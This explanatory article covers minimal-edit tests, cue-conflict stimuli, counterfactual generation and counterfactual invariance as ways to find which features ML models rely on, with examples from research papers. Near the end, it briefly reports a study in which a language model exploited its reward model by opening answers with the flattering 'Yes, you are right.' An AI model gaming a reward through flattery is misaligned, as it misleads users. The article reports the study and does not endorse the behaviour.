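# What minimal-edit tests show about a model's use of features, and the problem of unnatural inputs

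## Testing a trained model by editing its inputs

In a minimal-edit test, a researcher changes one feature of an input to a machine learning model, leaves the rest alone, and compares the model's output before and after. The feature might be the name on a job application or a shadow on an X-ray. In a related design, the researcher builds an input in which two features that normally go together point to different answers, and records which feature the output follows. Researchers use both designs to find out what a model's outputs depend on, which matters if a hospital or an employer plans to act on those outputs.

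A trained model can be treated here as a fixed function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, and returns an output, such as the word "cow" or a probability. A training procedure selects this function from a very large family of candidates by adjusting numerical weights until the outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples. The examples come from some source, perhaps the scanners of three hospitals or the reviews on one website. The training distribution is the probability distribution that describes how often each kind of input turns up in that source. Developers then usually check the model on examples they held back from training, drawn from the same distribution.

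A cue is a feature of an input that a model could use to reach its output. In an image of an animal, the animal's outline and the grass behind it are both cues to its species.

### What a high test score leaves open

Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can do well on most pictures of cows by detecting grass, but fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected similar cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token visible in the image, and it based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Animals can also rely on unintended cues. Rats in one laboratory seemed to tell subtly different colours apart in a maze, but this apparent ability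 disappeared when the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

A toy example in the same paper shows why testing on held-back data can fail to reveal which features a model uses. A small network learned to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than random guessing. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three score the same on held-back data because those pictures have the same layout.

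Models with nearly the same test accuracy can respond differently to the same edit. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. The versions differed only in the random numbers used during training, and their test accuracy ranged from 96.0 to 96.5%. The researchers then took sentences in which the pronoun could refer to a profession, switched the pronoun's gender, and measured how much the probability of the profession changed. The correlation between this change and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the versions. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test.

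The problem persists in larger models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 questions about images without the images. On six standard benchmarks, the models kept an average of 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. A small text-only model, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on the benchmark's held-out portion. Because most of the score was available without the images, the score is poor evidence that a model uses them. These results do not prove that a model ignores an image when it has one.

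### Two cues and four cells

The smallest version of the problem has two cues, colour and shape, with two values each. Suppose every training picture shows either a red square, labelled 1, or a blue triangle, labelled 0. A colour rule ("output 1 if the object is red") and a shape rule ("output 1 if the object is square") behave as follows.

| | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | Half of the training pictures, label 1. Both rules output 1. | No training pictures. The colour rule outputs 1, the shape rule 0. |
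| **Blue** | No training pictures. The colour rule outputs 0, the shape rule 1. | Half of the training pictures, label 0. Both rules output 0. |

Both rules are perfect on the training data, and on any amount of further data from the same source. The reason is visible in the quantity that training tries to minimise, the average error over the training distribution:

average error = ½ × error(red square) + ½ × error(blue triangle) + 0 × error(red triangle) + 0 × error(blue square)

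The model's outputs in the empty cells are multiplied by zero, whatever they are. D'Amour and colleagues connect this to a failure of positivity, the condition in causal inference that every relevant combination of variables has a probability above zero.

There are four ways to fill two empty cells with a 0 or a 1, so two more rules fit the data: "output 1 only if the object is red and square" and "output 1 if it is red or square". An experimenter who shows the model a red triangle and gets a 1 has ruled out the shape rule, but must also test a blue square to tell the colour rule from the "or" rule.

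Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment with real networks in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They built training sets in which several cues always agreed, which they called "diagonal" after the filled cells of the table. They then tested the networks on all the cells and scored each network once per cue, counting an answer as correct if it matched that cue. If each cue has L values, a network that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% on that cue and 1/L on every other. With simple drawn shapes and L = 3, all the network types they tried scored near 100% on colour, and two of the three types scored about 33% on everything else. The results were less clear with photographs of faces. Ethnicity was the strongest of the labelled cues, ahead of gender and age, but none of them explained the networks' perfect score on the diagonal. Scimeca and colleagues suspect the networks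 used a further, unlabelled cue, a possibility that can never be fully ruled out with real data.

### Contrast pairs

Outside toy data sets, researchers usually have to make the missing inputs, often by editing existing ones. A contrast pair is two inputs that the researcher intends to differ in only one feature. Linguists have long used similar pairs, made of words that differ in a single sound and in meaning.

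Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews, turning negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

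A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on the original reviews, got 80% of the originals right but only 51% of the edited ones, about what guessing would get. It had given weight to words like "romantic" and "horror", which are associated with good and bad reviews respectively in the data. The workers had left these words in place because they express no opinion. BERT's accuracy fell much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. The edited reviews can also be used for training, hence the name "counterfactually augmented data". After training on originals and edits together, the word-weighing classifier scored 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the edits.

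Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edits only for testing. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test example, made by experts and usually with a different correct answer. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right, including the original. One pair, for a program that parses grammar, was "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". In the first sentence, the phrase beginning with "with" attaches to "talks", and in the second it attaches to "demanded". The parser was consistent on 17.3% of such sets. Since there were only two plausible attachments, Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser almost never changed its attachment in response to the words after "with". An ordinary accuracy figure would have been unlikely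 to show how little the parser used this cue.

Gardner and colleagues edited examples from ten data sets, and models' scores fell on all ten, by as much as 25.7 points on a reading-comprehension task. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits barely changed the difficulty for people. These human scores cannot show whether the edits were unfamiliar to the models. Gardner and colleagues also warn that passing the test proves little, since a handful of edits cannot cover all the inputs similar to an example.

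Only some edits should change a model's output. In the BERT experiment, switching a pronoun's gender should not have changed which noun it referred to, but erasing a lesion from a medical image should change the output substantially. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), three frontier models still reported between 36.8 and 66.2% of the erased lesions, across six ways of prompting and configuring them.

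### Cue-conflict stimuli

A cue-conflict stimulus, such as the red triangle, is an input in which two cues that normally agree point to different answers. The best-known example, from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues' *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), is a picture with the outline of a cat and elephant skin in place of fur. The researchers made it with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image in the surface texture of another. A standard image classifier gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. Its top answer for the repainted version was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, followed by indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan. It gave the same three answers, in the same order, for a plain patch of elephant skin. People mostly go by the outline in such pictures. Researchers still disagree about what the pictures show about image classifiers.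 *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects, among other things, that the repainted surfaces also carry colour and pieces of outline.

The method comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. There the two cues often disagree only slightly, and experimenters measure how much weight each cue gets rather than which one wins. For example, an image might put a marker at 0.40 along a line while a sentence puts it at 0.50. If the model answers 0.47, its answer is three tenths of the way from the text's value to the image's, so the image has a weight of 0.3. In an experiment of this type on six models, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports mean image weights from 0.01 to 0.49.

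### Edits as interventions

Editing an input tells us more than looking for correlations across many inputs, and the standard explanation comes from the philosophy of causation. Woodward uses the example of a barometer in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so readings predict storms. But if someone sets the needle by hand, using a coin toss to choose its position, the readings are no longer related to the weather. An intervention on a variable is a change that sets it from outside and can affect other things only through that variable. Setting the needle by hand is an intervention, but lowering it by lowering the air pressure is not, because the pressure also affects the storm directly.

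For a trained model, a latent factor affects the input, and the input affects the output. A latent factor is a property of the situation that the input's words or pixels express, such as the writer's opinion of the film in the film reviews. That opinion shapes the words, and the words determine the model's output. The film's genre also shapes the words, and genre and opinion are correlated in the data. Comparing the model's outputs on reviews of horror films and romances is therefore like reading the barometer, while changing only the word "horror" to "romantic" in a review is closer to setting the needle.

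Editing a model's input automatically meets part of Woodward's condition. The model has no access to the world except through its input, so any change in output that results from the edit must have come through the input. Attributing that change to one cue is harder, since an edit may alter several cues at once and the output may respond to any of them. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply Woodward's approach to language models by intervening on one factor and taking the change in the model's behaviour as the measure of that factor's importance. Kaushik and colleagues are more cautious about their rewritten reviews. They say that one might think of the edits as interventions, but concede that no automatic tool maps a text onto separate factors.

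### Where the training data run out

The definition of an intervention allows it to produce inputs unlike anything the model has met before. An input is off-manifold if it combines features in a way that never or almost never occurred in the training data. The name comes from geometry. Nearly all possible grids of coloured pixels look like static, and photographs occupy a thin region that researchers picture as a curved surface, or manifold. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) adds that natural data typically cover a broader range than the data set a model learned from. An input can therefore be off-manifold for a given model without being unusual in itself. For example, a red triangle is an ordinary shape, but it is off-manifold for a network trained only on red squares and blue triangles.

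The colour rule and the shape rule give different outputs only in the empty cells, so a researcher has to test there to tell them apart. The central difficulty with such tests is that training placed no constraint on the model's output in those cells. Suppose the model outputs 1 for a red triangle and 0 for a blue square. To conclude from this that it also used colour on the red squares and blue triangles, the researcher has to assume that it treats unfamiliar inputs the way it treats familiar ones.

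Researchers who edit text know about this risk. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, search automatically for small edits that flip a model's output, and want the edited text to be fluent so that unnatural text does not cause the flip. When Jacovi and colleagues blank out words, they use models trained on text with blanked-out words. But even careful human editing seems to leave traces. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could learn to tell edited film reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

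In at least one case where the rules are fully known, some models used a rule on unfamiliar inputs that they did not use on familiar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well: accept if there are as many opening as closing brackets, or accept if the brackets also nest properly. The researchers then tested the networks on strings where the two rules disagree, with equal numbers of each bracket but improper nesting. Many networks followed one of the two rules, but a small group went by whether the first bracket was an opening one. On the training distribution, that rule would wrongly accept half of the strings that should be rejected. These networks were at least 99% accurate there, so they cannot have been using it on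 familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the rule early in training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar inputs.

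## Changing pixels and words versus changing what they describe

Suppose a researcher takes a man's biography, changes every "he" to "she", and finds that an occupation classifier now gives "paralegal" a higher probability. The researcher has learned how the output responds to the pronouns in this text. The test does not establish whether the classifier would also have favoured "paralegal" more if the person had been a woman, because a woman's biography might have differed in other ways too, such as the first name or the career it described.

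The first result is a token-level effect, which is the change in output when particular words or pixels change. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes. A latent-level effect is the change in output that would follow if the person or object behind the input had been different and the input had changed as a result.

### What running the model settles

Write f for the model, x for the original input and x′ for the edited one.

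token-level effect = f(x′) − f(x)

Running the model on both inputs gives this number exactly, without any assumptions about how biographies come to be written. The number is correct even if x′ is a text nobody would write, but it describes only this pair of inputs.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the latent-level effect for restaurant reviews. In simplified notation:

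latent-level effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

C is the latent factor, such as the quality of the food, and c′ is its new value. The expression do(C = c′) means an intervention sets C to c′. U = u holds fixed everything else about the diner's visit, and E averages over the reviews that could have resulted. Running f is no harder than before, but the researcher now needs a second model, of how latent factors produce inputs, to know which reviews the altered visit would have produced.

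Sometimes the two effects are the same. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) asked language models to grade solutions to maths problems. They ended each input with an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". Because they added this sentence themselves, they knew that a different opinion would have changed only that sentence.

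The same researchers also edited gender in biographies, where they had to assume a causal structure. In their model, gender and occupation may be correlated, but occupation determines the job-related content of a biography, and gender affects only names, pronouns and similar details. If gender also affects which jobs people get, or how biographers describe their work, then swapping names and pronouns does not produce the biography that the person would have had with a different gender. Some philosophers and social scientists dispute that gender or race is a valid cause at all, in which case the latent-level question may have no clear meaning.

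### Infer, set, regenerate

The standard way to answer a latent-level question comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of its causes and a background term. The background terms stand for everything the model leaves out. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through an example with three variables. They give the variables no meaning, but one can think of them as describing a pen stroke on a scale where 0 is average:

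thickness = U₁
darkness = thickness + U₂
ink = thickness + darkness + U₃

The background terms are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). One stroke has thickness 1, darkness 2 and ink 2. How much ink would it have had with darkness 3?

1. Infer the background (Pearl's term is abduction). The observed values fit only U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1.
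2. Set the factor (action). Replace the second equation with "darkness = 3" and leave the other two as they are.
3. Regenerate the rest (prediction). Thickness is still 1, so the ink is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

The result is an interventional counterfactual. If ink were the input to some classifier, the researcher would run the classifier on ink values of 2 and 3 and subtract one output from the other. Looking up existing strokes with darkness 3 would give a different answer. Their average ink is 4.5, because dark strokes tend to be thick.

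The answer depends on the equations, which data alone often cannot determine. Even the correct equation may not be enough. *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example Y = X × U₁ + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are background terms. If X is 1 and Y is 2, the background could be U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 1, or U₁ = 2 and U₂ = 0. Setting X to 2 then gives Y = 3 in the first case and Y = 4 in the second.

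### Changing the background instead

Step 2 breaks one of the model's laws, since darkness no longer depends on thickness. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the laws and changes the background values so that darkness comes out as 3. For the pen stroke, U₁ + U₂ has to equal 3, and infinitely many pairs satisfy this. The table shows three of von Kügelgen and colleagues' solutions, all with U₃ unchanged.

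| | Thickness | Darkness | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed stroke | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Interventional: darkness set to 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking: only U₂ changes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracking: only U₁ changes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Backtracking: U₁ and U₂ change equally | 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

To choose among them, the researcher has to say which backgrounds count as close to the original one. Let r be the variance allowed for U₁ divided by the variance allowed for U₂. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the most likely amount of ink is then 3 + r/(1 + r). This can be anywhere between 3 and 4, depending on the researcher's choice of r, which the data do not determine.

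The two kinds of counterfactual can also give opposite answers. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) gives an example in which one signal stops two production lines, A and B, and both have stopped. The question is whether B would have kept running if A had. An intervention that keeps A running leaves the signal on, so B still stops. Under backtracking, A could only have kept running because the signal was off, so B would have kept running too.

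This example also shows why backtracking tends to give more natural inputs. As long as the laws hold, one line never runs while the other is stopped, so the interventional counterfactual is off-manifold for a model trained on pictures of the factory. The backtracking counterfactual shows an ordinary working day. The difference is smaller when the laws are looser. The stroke with thickness 1 and darkness 3 is unusual but possible, and under the equations above it is only slightly less probable than the stroke with thickness 1.5. For three synthetic causal models, Liu and colleagues calculated what share of the probability in their interventional results fell on outcomes that the unchanged laws could also have produced. The shares were 100%, 88.08% and 0%.

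Backtracking has several limitations. It can give more than one answer, as the pen stroke shows, and sometimes it gives none. If the laws make A equal to B, no background produces a world in which they differ. Backtracking also cannot distinguish some causal structures, because the counterfactuals are identical whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third variable fixes both at the same value.

The most serious drawback of backtracking for a minimal-edit test is that other features may change along with the intended one. In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) applied backtracking to images of handwritten digits. In their data set, thick strokes tend to be more intense, and when they asked for a higher intensity, the digit also became thicker. The new digit looks like others in the data set, but if a classifier's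 output changes, the researcher cannot tell whether intensity or thickness was responsible. An interventional edit would have kept the thickness fixed, at the risk of producing a digit unlike any in the training data.

### Natural counterfactuals

Hao and colleagues propose a compromise called a natural counterfactual, which changes the causes of a factor only as far as realism requires. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, and Tom falls and injures Jerry. An intervention to prevent the fall would keep Tom on his feet despite the sudden braking, which may be physically impossible and is unlikely to appear in any data. A more natural counterfactual prevents the fall by having the bus slow down gradually.

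The method searches for the smallest total change to the factor and its causes that gives the factor the requested value and keeps every variable out of the extreme tails of its distribution given its own causes. A threshold ε defines the tails. If the plain intervention already meets both conditions, the method uses it without backtracking.

In the pen stroke example, getting darkness 3 at thickness 1 requires U₂ to be 2, which about 2% of strokes exceed. With ε = 0.01 this is acceptable, so the thickness stays at 1. With ε = 0.05, U₂ may not exceed about 1.64, so the thickness has to rise to about 1.36, and the ink is about 3.36. A stricter standard of realism therefore makes the edit less minimal.

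Hao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, using a causal model learned from examples. In one case, they changed a variable from 0.71 to 0.19 and predicted the effect on another variable. The prediction was off by 2.31 with the plain intervention and by 0.03 with backtracking. Across the test set, their method reduced the average error for changes to the same variable by 61.6%.

These figures compare answers to different questions, since the backtracked scenario also changes an earlier cause. They are good evidence that a learned model predicts better on inputs similar to its training data, but they do not show that backtracking recovers the effect of the original intervention. Some of the improvement also comes from leaving cases out. On handwritten digits, the thickness error after editing thickness fell from 0.336 with plain interventions to 0.139 with the strictest threshold.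 Thickness has no causes in that model, so the method could not backtrack and could only drop the unrealistic requests. Hao and colleagues accept that interventional counterfactuals, when correctly inferred, are better than natural ones at revealing the effects of specific actions.

### People as the model of the world

Nobody has equations that generate a review from the facts of a restaurant visit, so CEBaB, a data set built by Abraham and colleagues, uses human writers. Crowd workers received real restaurant reviews from OpenTable and wrote the review that would have resulted if one aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different and all else the same. Each edit had to make the review positive about that aspect, negative about it, or silent on it. Starting from 2,299 original reviews, this produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five workers checked each edit,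 and five rated each full text from one to five stars.

In a simplified example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars. Changing the food to bad gives "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating falls to two. Making the waiter friendly instead raises the rating to five. The ratings make CEBaB more useful than a set of edits alone, because researchers can compare the change in a model's output with the change in human readers' judgement.

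Abraham and colleagues estimate the latent-level effect by subtracting the model's output on the original review from its output on the rewritten one. A token-level effect is calculated the same way, but here the difference is treated as a latent-level effect because the worker is assumed to have written a review that the changed visit could have produced. The worker was not at the restaurant and has to guess the rest of the visit from the text. The rewrite is also a single text, whereas the definition averages over all the reviews that might have resulted.

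The wording of the instructions may matter too. Von Kügelgen and colleagues review experiments in which people backtracked more when asked about the causes of an imagined change, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. CEBaB's instruction to hold all else constant suggests an interventional reading.

Researchers can avoid editing by finding another real review with the desired combination of aspects. Its text is natural, but it describes a different diner's visit and may differ in other ways. Abraham and colleagues used this substitute as a baseline for methods that try to predict how a model will respond to a change in one aspect, and most of the published methods they tested did no better.

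### Language models as editors

Language models now do much of this rewriting. Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus change the person's gender in biographies of attorneys and paralegals. It had to change every sign of gender, including pronouns, titles, first names and names in e-mail addresses, while leaving everything else alone, including awkward phrasing. It could also declare an edit infeasible.

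A second model, Claude Sonnet, then judged each rewrite, given only the input text, the rewrite and the target gender. If a rewrite failed, Claude Opus corrected it once and Claude Sonnet judged it again. Each rewrite also had to pass five automatic checks:

- The text had changed.
- It did not contain the words "attorney", "lawyer" or "paralegal".
- The gender markers that the software detected matched the target.
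- The length was between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original.
- The editor had not slipped in a banned substitute for the job title.

The researchers discarded whatever still failed.

The edits clearly changed something that the classifiers used. Matton and colleagues trained six language models on data in which 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women, then tested them on data with the proportions reversed. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random paralegal as more likely to be a paralegal than a random attorney. The average score was 27.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. It rose to 91.3% when they averaged each model's outputs over a male and a female version of every biography.

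Letting the editor decline a task keeps some bad edits out of the data, but it also changes which people the results are about. The 291 paralegals in the test set were those whose biographies contained none of the three profession words and whom the editor could present as a man, as a woman and without any gender. A biography that centres on a women's professional network, for example, might be hard to rewrite as a man's. If the editor declines such cases, the test doesn't measure how a model treats them.

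### Image generators and three checks on them

For images, researchers can carry out the three steps with a trained generator, a network that produces an image from background noise and a list of factor values, such as a digit's thickness and intensity. Running the generator in reverse on a real image recovers the noise. The researcher then changes a factor and runs the generator forwards with the same noise. Some generators can be reversed exactly, but others use a separate encoder network that only approximates the reverse step, so the image may change in places nobody meant to edit.

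No photograph exists of the same scene with one factor changed, so researchers cannot compare the generated image with a real one. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, instead test for three properties that counterfactuals have in any causal model. G(x, a→b) denotes the image that the generator returns when given image x and an instruction to change a factor from a to b.

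**Composition** requires that setting a factor to the value it already has changes nothing. The error is the distance between the image x and the generator's output G(x, a→a), for example the average difference per pixel. Repeating this empty edit many times makes it easier to see how the generator corrupts images.

**Reversibility.** Changing a factor and then changing it back should restore the original. The error is the distance between x and G(G(x, a→b), b→a).

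**Effectiveness** means that the factor has the requested value, b, after the edit. The error is the difference between b and the value that a separate predictor estimates from the new image. Monteiro and colleagues call this predictor a pseudo-oracle, and it can be a hand-written program or a trained model. They measure effectiveness for each factor separately, so a generator that thickens a digit when the requested edit was only to darken it should score badly on thickness.

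Researchers have to read the three scores together. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator that always returns the original image is useless, yet scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. Composition is not well defined for generators that use guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the requested factor values on the image, so *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves it out. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter test, which compares several edits made one after another with the same edits made all at once.

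Even perfect scores would not show that an edited image is correct. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) cites theorems showing that the three properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. A generator could therefore satisfy all three and still implement the wrong causal model, for example one in which intensity affects thickness rather than the reverse. The effectiveness score also depends on the predictor. A trained predictor may rely on an unintended cue or misjudge an edited image that is unlike its training data.

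## What it means for an output not to depend on a factor

A researcher who can edit inputs still has to decide what result would count as the model not depending on a factor. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition for a model f that predicts a label Y from an input X. Z is a factor that the researcher thinks should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre when the model predicts a review's star rating. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

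f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Here z and z′ are any two values of Z, such as comedy and romance. X(z) is the input that would have existed if an intervention had set Z to z and left everything else alone. For a review of a comedy, X(comedy) is the review itself, and X(romance) is what the reviewer would have written if the film had been a romance. The equation has to hold for every input, apart from exceptions with a total probability of zero, so the latent-level effect of Z has to be zero in each case, not only on average.

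### Dividing up the input

Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts. In one of their examples, a model predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful (Y), and the factor is the review's sentiment (Z).

- Z does not affect some of the input, such as the review's topic.
- Z affects some features that have no effect on Y. These might include cheerful adjectives that readers ignore.
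- Z affects other features that do have an effect on Y. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful.

A model is counterfactually invariant if and only if it uses only the part of the input that Z does not affect. Invariance can make a model less accurate because the model has to ignore the extra detail that enthusiasm produces.

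Ordinary training often produces models that use the other parts, because Z and Y can be correlated even if neither causes the other. Book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also mark reviews as helpful more often. This is confounding, in which a common cause (here, the type of product) affects both variables. Selection can also create a correlation. If a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then genre and rating will be correlated in the data.

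### Two causal directions

An ordinary data set contains each input with only one value of Z, so it can't be used to check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant model must satisfy a condition that we can test on ordinary data. The condition depends on the causal direction.

**The label causes the features.** For example, a reviewer forms an opinion of a film and then writes a review to express it. In this case, an invariant model's output must be independent of Z among inputs with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

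**The features cause the label**, as when shoppers read a review and then decide whether it is helpful. In this case the output must be independent of Z across the whole data set, written f(X) ⊥ Z, assuming that the correlation between Z and Y does not come from selection. If the correlation comes only from selection, and the features that Z affects add nothing to the prediction once Z is known, the condition is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

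To see why the conditions differ, suppose that 30% of comedy reviews and 70% of romance reviews are positive. A model that classifies every review correctly, using only words that genre does not affect, is invariant to genre. But its output is correlated with genre, because it outputs "positive" for 30% of the comedy reviews and 70% of the romance reviews. The correlation disappears among reviews with the same label, since the model outputs "positive" for all the positive reviews and none of the negative ones.

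When the label is whether readers voted a review helpful, looking only at reviews with the same label can create a correlation between writing quality and sentiment. Suppose readers vote for a review if it is well written or about a book, and book reviews tend to be upbeat. Helpful reviews that are not about books must then be well written, and they are less often upbeat. Among helpful reviews, a model that scores only writing quality will therefore tend to give upbeat ones lower scores, even if quality and sentiment are unrelated in the full data set.

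### Training penalties

Developers can push a model towards either condition by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

average error + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of outputs differs between Z = 0 and Z = 1. The conditional penalty measures this difference separately for each label and adds up the results. Using the wrong penalty can do harm. In the film example, the marginal penalty would penalize the model that got every review right.

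Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by training BERT to predict whether Amazon clothing reviews had high ratings. The label causes the features here, because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. They attached one of two meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and", and made the choice of suffix correlate with the rating. They could then edit the factor exactly by swapping the suffixes. With the conditional penalty, the swap changed only 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and a marginal penalty strong enough to make the model insensitive to the suffix greatly reduced its accuracy.

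They also tried a more natural but less exact edit, swapping positive and negative adjectives. When the model predicted helpful votes, the marginal penalty made it less sensitive to the swap. When it predicted whether a product was clothing, which affects what reviewers write, the conditional penalty reduced that sensitivity and the marginal penalty increased it.

The conditions also matter for how a model performs on new data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies the theorem to data from several sources, with the source as Z. If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds, then

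P(output) = Σ P(output | Y = y) × P(Y = y), summed over the labels y

Z does not appear in this formula, so changing the correlation between source and label does not affect the model's overall accuracy, as long as each label stays equally common. Veitch and colleagues found a similar benefit in practice. They trained models on reviews where sentiment and label agreed 30% of the time, then tested them at other rates. At 80%, the unpenalised model for helpful votes did worse than guessing. Models with the matching penalty held up better, though somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

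In practice, it may be hard to tell which penalty to use. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied both to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In their data, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time. After training with an unpenalised reward model, the language model used this phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test prompts. The figure fell to 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The conditional penalty therefore did better, although the researchers' causal diagram had implied the marginal condition. On a test of discrimination by gender, race and age, the marginal penalty did better, with an average score of 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 for no penalty (lower is better).

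### Independence without invariance

Every invariant model satisfies the relevant independence condition, but a model can satisfy the condition without being invariant. For example, let Z and another feature, U, be fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let the model output Z XOR U, which is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

| Z | U | Output | Output after changing Z |
|---|---|---|---|
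| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four rows are equally likely. The output is 1 with probability 1/2 whether Z is 0 or 1, so it is statistically independent of Z. But changing Z flips the output in every row.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses this example in a proof and shows that it is one end of a continuous range. With everything else fixed, a yes/no output can respond to a yes/no factor Z in four ways: it can always be 0, always be 1, copy Z, or reverse Z. Suppose each of the two constant responses occurs for a share λ of inputs, and copying and reversing each occur for a share ½ − λ. The output then equals 1 for half of the inputs at either value of Z, whatever λ is. But the share of inputs for which Z makes no difference is 2λ, which ranges from 0% (the XOR model) to 100% (an invariant model).

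Independence alone therefore doesn't limit how often changing Z flips the output, but the overall rate of 1s does. If a model outputs 1 for 10% of inputs at each value of Z, changing Z can flip at most 20% of its outputs.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, among causal models with discrete variables that satisfy the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost never be invariant. If Z affects every feature, then in almost all such causal models only a constant output is invariant. These results are a reason not to infer invariance from independence. The penalties may still be useful, since training does not pick models at random, and in the experiments by Veitch and colleagues the matching penalty made models less sensitive to edits.

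### What paired edits add

Even a randomised experiment could miss the dependence in the XOR example. If a researcher set Z by coin toss for each input and compared the two groups' average outputs, the averages would match. A paired edit reveals the dependence because the researcher runs the model on both versions of the same input. Suppose there are N pairs. In a of them, the model says yes only to the version with Z = 1, and in b of them it says yes only to the version with Z = 0. Then

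flip rate = (a + b) / N

gap between the groups = |a − b| / N

Flips in opposite directions add up in the flip rate but cancel out in the gap.

Something close to this happens in real language models. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) asked models whether people in short descriptions earned more than $50,000 a year, then changed each person's sex and asked again. When it reasoned before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B said yes only to the male version in 348 of 4,999 pairs and only to the female version in 319. The answer therefore flipped in 13.3% of pairs, but the overall rate of yes answers differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the sexes. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so the flips were not due to randomness between runs. Some may still have had little to do with sex, since any small change in wording can alter a long chain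 of reasoning.

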